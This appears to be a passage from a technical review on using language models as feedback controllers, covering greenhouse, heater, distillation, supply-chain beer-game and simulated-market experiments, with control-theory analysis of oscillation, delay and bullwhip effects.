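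Rasheed and colleagues then changed the prompt to make low fan use the first priority and accuracy the second. Fan use fell in every version. The versions with a predictor also tracked a falling target less accurately, since the fan is the main means of cooling. Lower average use doesn't necessarily mean less switching, because a fan that runs for the first half of an hour has the same average use as one that switches on or off every minute.

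### What the prompt left out

The published prompts gave the target, current and surrounding temperatures, but not the heater's present setting, recent actions or earlier temperatures. GPT-4o, without tools and with the randomness of its output set to zero, therefore acts roughly like a fixed lookup table with one heater and fan setting for each combination of those three temperatures.

A controller whose prompt omits past temperatures and heater actions cannot account for heat that is still on its way. Suppose the greenhouse is 1 degree too cold. If the heater has just run at full power for ten minutes, more warmth is coming and the controller should ease off. If the heater has been off, the controller should turn it on. The prompt is identical in both cases, so the action is too. The controller also can't tell whether the temperature is rising or falling, which rules out derivative action,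 and it can't add up past errors, which rules out integral action.

A controller cannot apply switching hysteresis without information about whether the heater is on. Suppose the thresholds are half a degree either side of the target and the reading is 0.2 degrees above it. The controller should leave the heater as it is, whether on or off. Without the heater's state, it has to give the same output in both cases, so it effectively has a single threshold and the heater is prone to chattering.

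A tool can supply some of the missing history. One of the greenhouse predictors, a neural network with memory, takes the last ten temperatures and control settings as inputs, so its forecasts can account for the delayed effects of earlier heating. Another predictor uses only current values. Rasheed and colleagues did not test a prompt that differed only in including recent actions, so the experiment does not show how much of the oscillation came from leaving them out.

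Their companion paper, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), also reports running the greenhouse with model predictive control, a conventional method that plans its next moves using a model of the process. That model included past temperatures and inputs, and the paper describes the controller as robust and predictable. But the controllers differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history either.

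### Two heaters and a slow reply

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), language model agents had to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. The prompt included the current heater outputs. One agent proposed two power settings to run for 30 seconds. A second agent accepted them only if they would bring the average closer to the target, and otherwise sent them back for revision.

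They compared this arrangement with a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative action. The table gives the average error in degrees, weighted by time.

| Controller | Physical heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2.12 |

GPT-3.5's error was 35 per cent larger than PID's on the physical heaters and nearly three times as large in simulation, though Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar to PID. All of these models are several generations old.

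The simulation paused while the model computed its answer, but the real heaters kept running. On the physical system, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, although each setting was meant to last only 30. If the agent takes its next reading as soon as it sends a command, each command is based on a reading that is one cycle old. In the simple loop from the first section, that delay halves the largest stable gain.

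While the agents revised a proposal, the temperatures moved away from the values in the prompt. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, this mismatch often led to further revisions, which lengthened the delay. GPT-3.5 needed 59 revisions on the physical heaters and 19 in simulation.

The acceptance rule gives only weak protection against oscillation. A correction that overshoots still passes if the new error is smaller than the old one, so the rule allows any gain below 2 even if the forecast is perfect. The forecasts were often poor. In one example, a model that neglected heat losses predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, whereas the heat equation gave 0.5. An agent that overestimates its heater's effect this much will tend to heat too little, so this mistake makes the loop sluggish rather than oscillatory.

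### Setting targets for a distillation column

A language model can avoid the problem of slow replies by leaving fast corrections to a conventional controller. Rosenthal (2026) tested this in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, using a simulated column that separates a liquid into two products. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for a model predictive controller. Each run lasted an hour, or 12 decisions.

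The results depended on the task. When the column started away from its target, the 95th-percentile error (total deviation over a run) was 58.6 for the combined system and 162.1 for the conventional controller alone. However, about 416 of the 800 runs with the language model in this part of the test failed, which may make the combined system look better than it was. When the column started on target and had to resist a disturbance, adding the language model raised the error about tenfold, from 0.38 to 3.90. With another model, Nemotron-3-Super, the error was 1.7 to 2 times that of the conventional controller.

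Much of the damage came from positive feedback. At one operating point, a 20 per cent increase in the incoming flow pushed the product away from its specified purity. In six of ten runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the drifting purity as the new target. The conventional controller then followed that target, and the purity drifted further. The prompt included an instruction to minimise the error but did not make clear that the error meant deviation from the original specification.

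Rosenthal added one sentence to the prompt to remove the ambiguity. This eliminated the positive feedback, and the drift disappeared in all ten runs. The median error fell from 6.40 to 0.13, and the ten runs became numerically identical. The model now kept the original target for all 12 decisions, so a fixed target would have given the same result without a language model.

A separate safety check simulated the column's next 30 minutes under each proposed target and blocked the target if the column would break any of nine limits. At the operating point where the drift occurred, this cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.8. It did not bring the column back to specification, because the software replaced each blocked target with the last accepted one, which had already drifted.

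In a smaller test, Rosenthal used the language model, with the original prompt, to set the targets for ordinary PID controllers. This combination did worse than the same controllers with fixed targets after each of the four disturbances. When the incoming flow rose by 20 per cent, for example, the error was 1.02 with the language model and 0.33 with fixed targets.

### A live plant with limits on every change

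In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change settings on a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Guardrails limited the range of each setting, the size of each step, the total change per hour and the time between changes. The agents brought the controlled quantity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

This result is encouraging for a physical plant, but a quantity that swings through the band also counts as having entered it. The agents also ran with guardrails, and the limits on step size may have kept swings small regardless of what the agents decided.

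Joo and Kim also tested how much agents gain from knowledge of the plant, using nine tasks replayed from its records. They gave four open-weight models, with 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters, a text describing the plant's sensors, couplings and past faults. The text increased by about 20 percentage points the rate at which the models avoided the most plausible mistake. One lesson from the plant's history was that a status flag can indicate normal operation while the drying unit goes through an abnormal cycle, so an agent that sees only the flag would miss the oscillation.

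### One agent for each variable

When one actuator affects several quantities, their controllers may output conflicting settings for it. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) gives the example of a barn with a single fan. Keeping carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million may require a faster fan, while keeping the barn above 5 °C may require a slower one. Engineers resolve such conflicts with selectors. A MAX selector passes on the highest speed it receives, a MIN selector passes on the lowest, and the output of the last selector sets the fan speed.

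Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, applied this structure to language models. In a four-day dairy-barn ventilation scenario, each agent ran Qwen 2.5 7B, managed one variable and made a decision every five minutes. Fixed selector rules resolved every conflict, regardless of the models' answers. A second version gave the coordinating role to Claude, which acted less often. Each agent also logged its reasons in plain language for the operators.

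The fixed rules determine which demand is used, but that demand can still oscillate. If the agent for carbon dioxide alternates between requesting 40 and 80 per cent fan speed while the others request less, a MAX selector passes every swing to the fan. *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy* (2026) found a similar problem in a simulated cattle barn run by a learning optimiser. A safety filter stopped heating and ventilation from working against each other, but the commands still changed abruptly and reversed repeatedly.

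### Did a cap on each change help?

Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, make the most direct claim that limiting a model's changes improves control. They simulated a care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Every seven days, Llama 3 8B assessed the loneliest residents. In one version, fixed formulas used these assessments to adjust the parameters of the home's programme of visits and social events, each by at most 0.05 at a time. In another, the language model chose the new values itself, anywhere within the allowed range.

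| Version | Average loneliness at the end |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.717 |
| Language model sets the parameters | 0.687 |
| Fixed programme | 0.674 |
| Formulas with limited changes | 0.607 |

Loneliness was 11.7 per cent lower when the formulas set the parameters than when the language model did. The parameters oscillated under the model but moved steadily to their limits under the formulas. Zhong and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the cap. The comparison used four random seeds per version.

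The experiment doesn't isolate the cap, however. When Zhong and colleagues changed it to 0.03 or 0.08, average loneliness stayed exactly the same on the two seeds they tested. This may be because, in their equations, the adjustable cap appears only in the formula for social events, and the intensity of those events never changed in any run. The formulas for home visits used fixed steps of 0.02 and 0.05.

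Those formulas could also only make the visit rules more generous, by lowering the loneliness needed to qualify and raising the chance of a visit. Visits reduced loneliness in the simulation and the score did not count their cost, so this gave the formulas an advantage over the fixed programme, which kept the less generous starting values. A fairer test of the cap would limit the language model's own changes to 0.05 and leave everything else the same. A fixed programme with the most generous settings would show how much the gradual adjustment added.

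### Networks, servers and hidden swings

In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), Kara, Mate and colleagues tested small open models on two simulated computer networks, running each configuration ten times. In one network, the controller had to balance energy use against lost data. With an agent running Qwen3.5-9B as the controller, the network lost 6.5 per cent of data packets, compared with 11.4 per cent under rules written by experts, but used about 12 per cent more energy.

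In the other network, the controller cut and restored links to contain malware. Guardrail software rejected 90 per cent of the changes the Qwen agent proposed, mostly because they would have left a computer with too few connections. The agent therefore made about one change every ten steps. A record of this network could look stable even if the agent's proposals were erratic, because the guardrail blocked most of them.

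Kara and colleagues report averages for each run and acknowledge that their measures may not capture stability and smoothness. The same limitation affects the greenhouse and two-heater results. A room that is always 1 degree too warm has the same average absolute error and root-mean-square error as one that alternates between 1 degree too warm and 1 degree too cold. In the two-heater simulation, GPT-4o had a larger average error than GPT-3.5, but Vyas and Mercangöz describe GPT-4o's control actions as smoother.

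Infrequent measurements can also hide swings. For some comparisons, Rosenthal recorded the distillation column's state once per five-minute decision interval. In one example, the true peak between readings was about 2.7 times the recorded peak.

Server autoscaling, in which software adds or removes machines as demand changes, is prone to the same problems because new machines take time to start. Tests of language models in this role need feedback from the running system, because a plan that is stable in simulation may still cause oscillation on real servers if the simulation gets their delays wrong. *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum* (2026), a survey of language models that manage computing resources, does not count a controller as closed-loop if its only feedback comes from other models or simulations inside the controller.

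### Controlling directly or designing the controller

A language model can also design or tune a conventional controller, which then runs the loop. The model's response time then does not delay corrections, and engineers can check the gains before using them. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) divides this work among agents that model the machine, choose and tune its controller, adapt the controller to the real equipment and monitor the result. The framework requires validation before deployment.

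In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models turned requests such as "settle within three seconds" into numerical requirements. An optimisation program then calculated fixed gains and checked that the loop was stable. With GPT-5, the system found a stable controller for all 14 benchmark problems, while a single run of the optimisation did so for 57 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded less often than GPT-5. If the program cannot meet the requirements, it reports failure and the models revise them, so a bad request can be caught before it reaches the machine, whereas a bad answer from a model that controls a heater directly can take effect immediately.

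The stability check applies to the equations the program received, and a real machine may differ from them. The check also allows some oscillation. To settle in three seconds, deviations must shrink by a factor of about 50 in that time, but they can change direction any number of times. A loop that swings at 10 radians per second could complete nearly five cycles in those three seconds and still pass. Li and colleagues measured overshoot but did not limit it in the optimisation.

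The case for using language models to design controllers, rather than as controllers themselves, therefore rests more on theory than on direct comparisons. None of these experiments tests the same model in both roles on the same plant. The design benchmarks also start from known linear equations, while the greenhouse and air-handling experiments involved imperfect sensors and unmodelled heat flows.

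## Experiments with language models managing a supply chain

In most of the experiments in the previous section, one model controlled one machine. In a supply chain, each firm controls its own stock, and its orders are the demand its supplier must meet. If one firm overshoots, its supplier has to cope with the resulting swing in demand.

The standard experiment on such chains is the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. The chain consists of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each firm ships what it can to its customer and decides how much to order from its supplier (the factory decides how much to brew). Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what the public buys, and the players may not talk to each other. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep the total cost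 low.

Human teams usually produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more the further a firm is from the consumer. A modest rise in sales can make the factory's orders rise sharply and then fall to zero.

### Forgetting what is already on order

Suppose goods arrive three weeks after a firm orders them, the supplier always has enough, and the firm wants to end each week with 12 cases in stock. Customers have been buying 4 cases a week, but from week 1 they buy 8.

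One manager orders enough to replace the week's sales and close the whole gap between stock and its target, but ignores goods in transit. Another counts those goods and orders enough to bring stock plus goods in transit to 36 cases, the target of 12 plus three weeks of sales.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
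| Stock, ignoring goods on order | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Order, ignoring goods on order | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stock, counting goods on order | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Order, counting goods on order | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In week 3 the first manager has an empty shelf and orders 20 cases, although 28 are already on the way. By week 7 the shelf holds 32 cases. The manager orders nothing for four weeks and runs out again in week 12. This is the unstable loop from the first section, with a gain of 1 and two steps of delay, except that orders cannot fall below zero. The supplier sees orders jump between 0 and 20 cases while customers steadily buy 8 a week.

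Even the second manager orders 20 cases once, because twice as many goods now have to be in transit. Some amplification is therefore sensible when sales change, and a supplier who sees only the order can't tell which kind of manager placed it.

### Thirty runs of the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with language-model agents. Customers bought 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Each model played 30 games of 25 weeks, always with the same demand, prompt and rules. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean.

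| Model | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |

The worst runs of GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick cost about 2.2 times each model's average, so a firm that tried either model only once could badly misjudge it.

All three models date from 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Results in this game change quickly from one generation to the next. Over 20 weeks, supply chain costs were 70 per cent lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82 per cent lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with the older Llama 3.3 70B.

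The prompt gave each agent its stock, its backlog, the incoming order, its own last order and its last delivery. Deliveries arrived three weeks after an order, so several orders could be outstanding at once, and an agent couldn't work out the total from its last order alone. The greenhouse prompt similarly left out the heater's recent settings. However, Long and colleagues found that adding information about goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, so the missing total doesn't fully explain the effect.

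### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for run-to-run variation that grows along the chain or over time. It differs from the ordinary bullwhip effect, which concerns swings within a single run. Let $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ be the order that firm $k$ places in week $t$ of run $r$, counting firms upwards from the retailer. The ordinary effect compares variances over the weeks of one run:

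$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_t\big(q_{k-1,t}^{(r)}\big)} > 1 .$$

Agent bullwhip compares variances across runs in the same week. With $\sigma_{k,t}^2 = \operatorname{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big)$, it occurs when

$$\sigma_{k,t}^2 > \sigma_{k-1,t}^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma_{k,t+1}^2 > \sigma_{k,t}^2 .$$

If a factory's orders swing from 0 to 40 in exactly the same weeks of every run, there is a strong bullwhip effect and no run-to-run variation.

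In the 30 games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Each firm's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks passed. An unusually large order changes the firm's stock and its supplier's backlog, and later decisions depend on both.

When demand also varies between runs, it contributes to the spread. Long and colleagues separate the two sources with the law of total variance, where $D$ is the path of customer demand:

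$$\operatorname{Var}(q_{k,t}) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q_{k,t}\mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}(q_{k,t}\mid D)\big].$$

The first term comes from demand and the second from the agents' own decisions. Suppose two demand paths are equally likely, and a factory orders 6 cases on average under one and 10 under the other. The first term is then 4. If the factory's orders also have a standard deviation of 3 cases between runs with the same demand, the second term is 9. The total variance is 13, and steadier demand could remove at most 4 of it.

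The second term can grow even if every firm counts its goods on order correctly. In a mathematical model of the chain, Long and colleagues let each firm update its forecast by a fraction $\lambda$ of the latest error and hold a target of $\theta$ times that forecast, including goods on order. Each firm also makes a fresh random error in its target every week, with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of firm $k$'s orders under fixed demand is then at least

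$$2\sigma^2\left(1+\Gamma+\dots+\Gamma^{k-1}\right), \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda} .$$

A common choice for a three-week delay is $\theta = 4$, which gives $\Gamma = 3.3$ if $\lambda$ is 0.2. The retailer's orders then have a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and the factory's at least $103\sigma^2$, so the factory's standard deviation is at least seven times the retailer's. Each firm mistakes its customer's random errors for information about demand, much as people in Deming's funnel experiment correct for random scatter. The model allows negative orders, and nobody fitted it to the language models' decisions, so it explains how the spread can grow but doesn't predict how large it will be.

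### Constant demand and majority votes

To isolate the agents' contribution, Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 cases a week in every run, so changes in demand could not cause variation in orders. Orders still varied between runs, and the variation grew upstream and over time.

Long and colleagues then tried a common remedy for unreliable answers, asking the model many times for each decision and using the most frequent answer. With either 10 or 100 samples per decision, results still differed widely between runs, and some runs included extreme orders. Using the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the problem is the model's ordering rule, which responds too strongly to backlogs and gives too little weight to goods already on order.

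The ordering rule can't be the only reason the runs diverge, because runs with the same start, demand and prompt can differ only if something random enters them. A vote removes that randomness only when one answer is clearly ahead. If a model answers "8" in 26 per cent of samples and "12" in 24 per cent, with the rest spread over other numbers, a vote over 100 samples would still choose 12 more than a third of the time. The supply chain would then enlarge the difference between runs, and the ordering rule affects by how much.

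Making the model fully deterministic would remove the variation without improving the decisions. A model that tends to over-order would then over-order in every run. A later section covers how repeatable models' trading choices are.

### Budget caps and training

One remedy was a guardrail that gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked orders the agent could not pay for. In 20-week games, this cut average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 per cent for Qwen.

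Over 25 weeks the cap helped Qwen much more. Its average cost fell by 22 per cent, its coefficient of variation fell from 26 to 12 per cent, and its worst run cost 45 per cent less. Here the cap limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. The researchers knew that total in advance, which a real firm would not. If demand tripled unexpectedly, the same cap would block orders the firm needed. A cap on total spending also permits one huge order early in the game, if the agent can pay for it.

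The other remedy changed the model itself. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method. The model plays a batch of games, and training compares their costs and makes the decisions that led to lower costs more likely and the others less likely. All four firms used the same model, so it was trained on decisions from all four, but during play each firm's decisions were based only on that firm's own readings.

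Training cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952, the coefficient of variation from 26 to 13 per cent and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. The training games used random demand, with averages between 5 and 20 cases a week, while the test used the standard jump from 4 to 8. The model had therefore learned more than one demand pattern, although the chain and its costs were the same in training and testing. Adding the budget cap to the trained model improved results only slightly further.

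When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the spread between runs fell only slightly and extreme orders remained. The average cost was higher than with no training.

They attribute the difference to feedback about the whole chain, but their own comparison of reward schemes complicates that explanation. The best scheme, which produced the figures above, scored each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it, not by the chain's total. The separately trained firms also learned from their own costs. The clearest remaining difference is that a single model learned from all four positions in the chain.

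### The comparison with student teams

The best set-up cost 80 per cent less than the average student team. It combined Qwen, a budget cap and a central program that told every firm what customers had bought that week. (The text of the study identifies the model as Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed results label it Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

The student average comes from 11 teams at Georgia Tech that played for 20 weeks. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth, whose cost was 208,920. Five of the 11 teams had costs below 1,100 and four had costs above 4,700, so a few bad games raised the average to 3,207, well above the median of 1,735.

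| Set-up, 20 weeks | Mean cost | Against the student mean | Against the student median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | −33% | +23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | −35% | +20% |
| GPT-5 mini, shared demand and cap | 1,596 | −50% | −8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, shared demand and cap | 1,063 | −67% | −39% |
| Qwen, shared demand and cap | 652 | −80% | −62% |

Without help, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick beat the average team but not the median one. The comparison in the last column puts the models at a disadvantage because their means include their own bad games. Still, much of their advantage came from avoiding disastrous games. The best student team, at 695.5, came close to Qwen's best average without a cap or shared information.

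Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students in this game. None of these comparisons includes inventory software with a fixed formula, which is what a company would normally use.

### Do models overreact as people do?

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran each set-up 32 times, with each run lasting 20 weeks. Customer demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8, with a variance of 6.7. The table compares the variance of orders in teams of identical models with data from human players at two universities.

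| Players | Mean variance | Median variance | Median with shared stock data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, UT Dallas | 8,434 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, UW–Madison | 1,148 | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The medians for people and models are much closer than the means, which make people look far less stable. GPT-4.1's median is higher than that of one human group. As in the student data, the largest difference between people and models is in the rare extreme cases.

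All the models showed a bullwhip effect, and all gave too little weight to goods on order. To test this, Jiang and colleagues estimated how strongly a firm's orders responded to its stock and to its outstanding orders. A manager who counted both fully would cut the next order by the same amount for a case on the way as for a case in the warehouse. In every set-up, even with GPT-5, the cut was smaller for a case on the way.

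People are also known to make this mistake, but the models did not necessarily learn it from human writing, because agents trained from scratch on the game with two reinforcement-learning methods made it too. A simple formula that subtracts goods on order avoided the mistake and showed no significant bullwhip effect.

When Jiang and colleagues gave the stronger model only to the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, that firm's own cost fell but the total cost of the chain rose. Giving it instead to the retailer, the only firm that sees real demand, brought a modest improvement. A company that looked only at its own costs when testing an upgraded agent could therefore approve a change that raised the total cost of the chain.

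Models seem less prone than people to chase noise. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had older models forecast the next value of a series. They measured the forecaster's gain, which is how far each forecast moved towards the latest result as a share of the last error.

| Forecaster | Stable series (ideal 0) | Unstable series (ideal 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
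| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The models had a lower gain than people in both series. This helped in the stable series, where every change was noise. By the formula in the first section, a gain of 0.59 raises the variance of the forecast error by 42 per cent, while a gain of 0.15 raises it by 8 per cent. The lower gain hurt in the unstable series, where most changes lasted and the models adjusted too slowly. After five steps, a forecaster with a gain of 0.26 has still missed more than a fifth of a lasting change.

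Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found, in *AIM-Bench*, that models chased recent demand less than people do when ordering for a single day at a time. The same five models did badly in the beer game, where all of them showed a bullwhip effect, measured as the ratio between the standard deviations at neighbouring firms. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite avoided the other main bias in the single-day task, a pull towards average demand, yet had the highest ratios in the beer game, 19.22 and 28.61. A test without delays or carried-over stock evidently doesn't show how a model will behave in a loop.

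### When shared information helps

If each firm overreacts because it sees only its customer's orders, giving it more information should reduce the overreaction. The studies tested this with different information and got different results. The fifth study, *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), gave open models access to supply-chain textbooks and told the agents to be cautious, neutral or willing to take risks.

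| Study | What the firms could see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Current customer demand | Costs fell by 7 to 38% in four models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Every firm's stock and backlog | Order variance fell in all four models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Information about partners | Bullwhip effect generally fell; GPT-4o copied its partners |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every firm's stock plus goods on order | Order variance fell clearly in only a few of 11 older models |
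| Wang and colleagues | The supplier's stock, backlog and delivery times | Variance fell for cautious and neutral agents, with mixed results for risk-takers |

Customer demand is the easiest of these to use, because each firm would otherwise have to guess it from distorted orders. More detail didn't always help. When Long and colleagues added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse than they had with current demand alone.

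Stock figures require more interpretation, because a firm that sees its customer's low stock may prepare for a large order or may wrongly treat the shortage as extra demand. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, sharing stock figures reduced order variance for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and, according to their detailed results, for Llama 3.3 70B. Variance appeared to increase for GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 32B.

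Jiang and colleagues' more favourable result could come partly from a difference in their prompts. The prompt for the sharing condition also told the agents to make decisions that were best for the whole chain, and the ordinary prompt did not.

Wang and colleagues' cautious agents had the most to gain from sharing information, partly because their role called for over-ordering to avoid shortages. Sharing reduced the amplification of the manufacturer's order variance from about 54,000 times to 378 times. Among the risk-takers, sharing cut the manufacturer's amplification from 246 to 112 but raised the retailer's from 1.46 to 2.38 and the wholesaler's from 6.13 to 9.27. Wang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so those two increases may be due to chance.

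A low bullwhip ratio can also be a bad sign. When GPT-4o could see its partners' information, it tended to copy what they did, and its ratio fell almost to zero. A ratio near zero means a firm's orders hardly change when its customer's orders change. This keeps orders stable along the chain, but if sales doubled permanently, the firm would keep ordering the old amount until it ran out of stock.

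## Simulated markets with language-model traders

In a market, all traders' orders move the same price, which every trader reads before ordering again, whereas a firm's orders in the beer game reach only its own supplier. Traders' mistakes partly cancel when they differ, but traders that run similar language models may all err in the same direction at once.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this in a simulated market for a single asset with a known true value. After each round the price moves by

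$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta\,\frac{\text{net}_t}{N},$$

where $\text{net}_t$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, and $N$ is the number of traders. The price impact $\delta$ is how far the price moves when the average trader buys one share. It is large in a thin market, where few others stand ready to trade.

Ross and colleagues split each trader's order into two parts:

$$a_t^{(i)} = \lambda_i\,(F - P_{t-1}) + r_t^{(i)} .$$

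The first part corrects mispricing. $F$ is the true value, and $\lambda_i$ is the number of shares the trader buys for each dollar the price is below $F$. The remainder $r_t^{(i)}$ is everything else, such as a response to a recent trend. If the price is $100 and the true value is $120, a trader with a $\lambda$ of 1.5 buys 30 shares as a correction. If it buys 34, the remainder is 4.

If the remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between traders, the variance of their average is

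$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r_t) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not depend on $N$. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model's remainder and a floor of 0.010, which imply a correlation of about 0.48. By the formula, eight traders have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if their remainders were independent. Adding thousands more traders would lower the variance only to about 0.010.

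### Do better models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the response to mispricing, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, whether capability was measured by the MMLU-Pro knowledge test or by a rating based on people's preferences. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

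The trend is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The remainder also includes sensible responses to trends and analysts' views, so more capable models may correlate more simply because they interpret the same evidence in the same way. A higher correlation need not raise the floor, because more capable models may also have a smaller $\sigma^2$.

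*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in markets where small models bet on the answers to quiz questions. The errors of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did no better. The correlation between different model families was 0.40, so ten such forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

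Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model more likely to give preferred answers. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. Their advice to mix models is compatible with the finding about providers, because they compared copies of one model with different models, while Ross and colleagues compared only different models. Replacing copies with other models should therefore help, but choosing those models from several companies may add little.

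Language-model traders can trade in the same direction without copying each other if they reach the same conclusion from the same news. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own private information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals.

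### When would the price overshoot?

Ross and colleagues then let models trade for 100 rounds. The true value jumped from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 at two thirds. Each market contained copies of one model and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The models received a noisy estimate of the true value. As the models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value for all three models tested.

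The derivation that follows is the author's own and does not appear in their paper. Let $e_t = F - P_t$ be the mispricing, and ignore the remainders. If the average trader buys $\lambda$ shares per dollar of mispricing, the price rule gives

$$e_t = (1-\delta\lambda)\,e_{t-1} .$$

This is the one-variable loop without delay, with a gain of $\delta\lambda$. The price overshoots when $\delta\lambda$ exceeds 1, and the swings grow without limit when it exceeds 2.

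| Model | Measured $\lambda$ | Average mispricing ($) | Overshoots if $\delta$ exceeds | Diverges if $\delta$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

Ross and colleagues do not give the value of $\delta$ they used, but their results suggest it was well below these thresholds. Models that traded more aggressively had smaller errors. If the price had been overshooting, a higher $\lambda$ would have made the errors larger.

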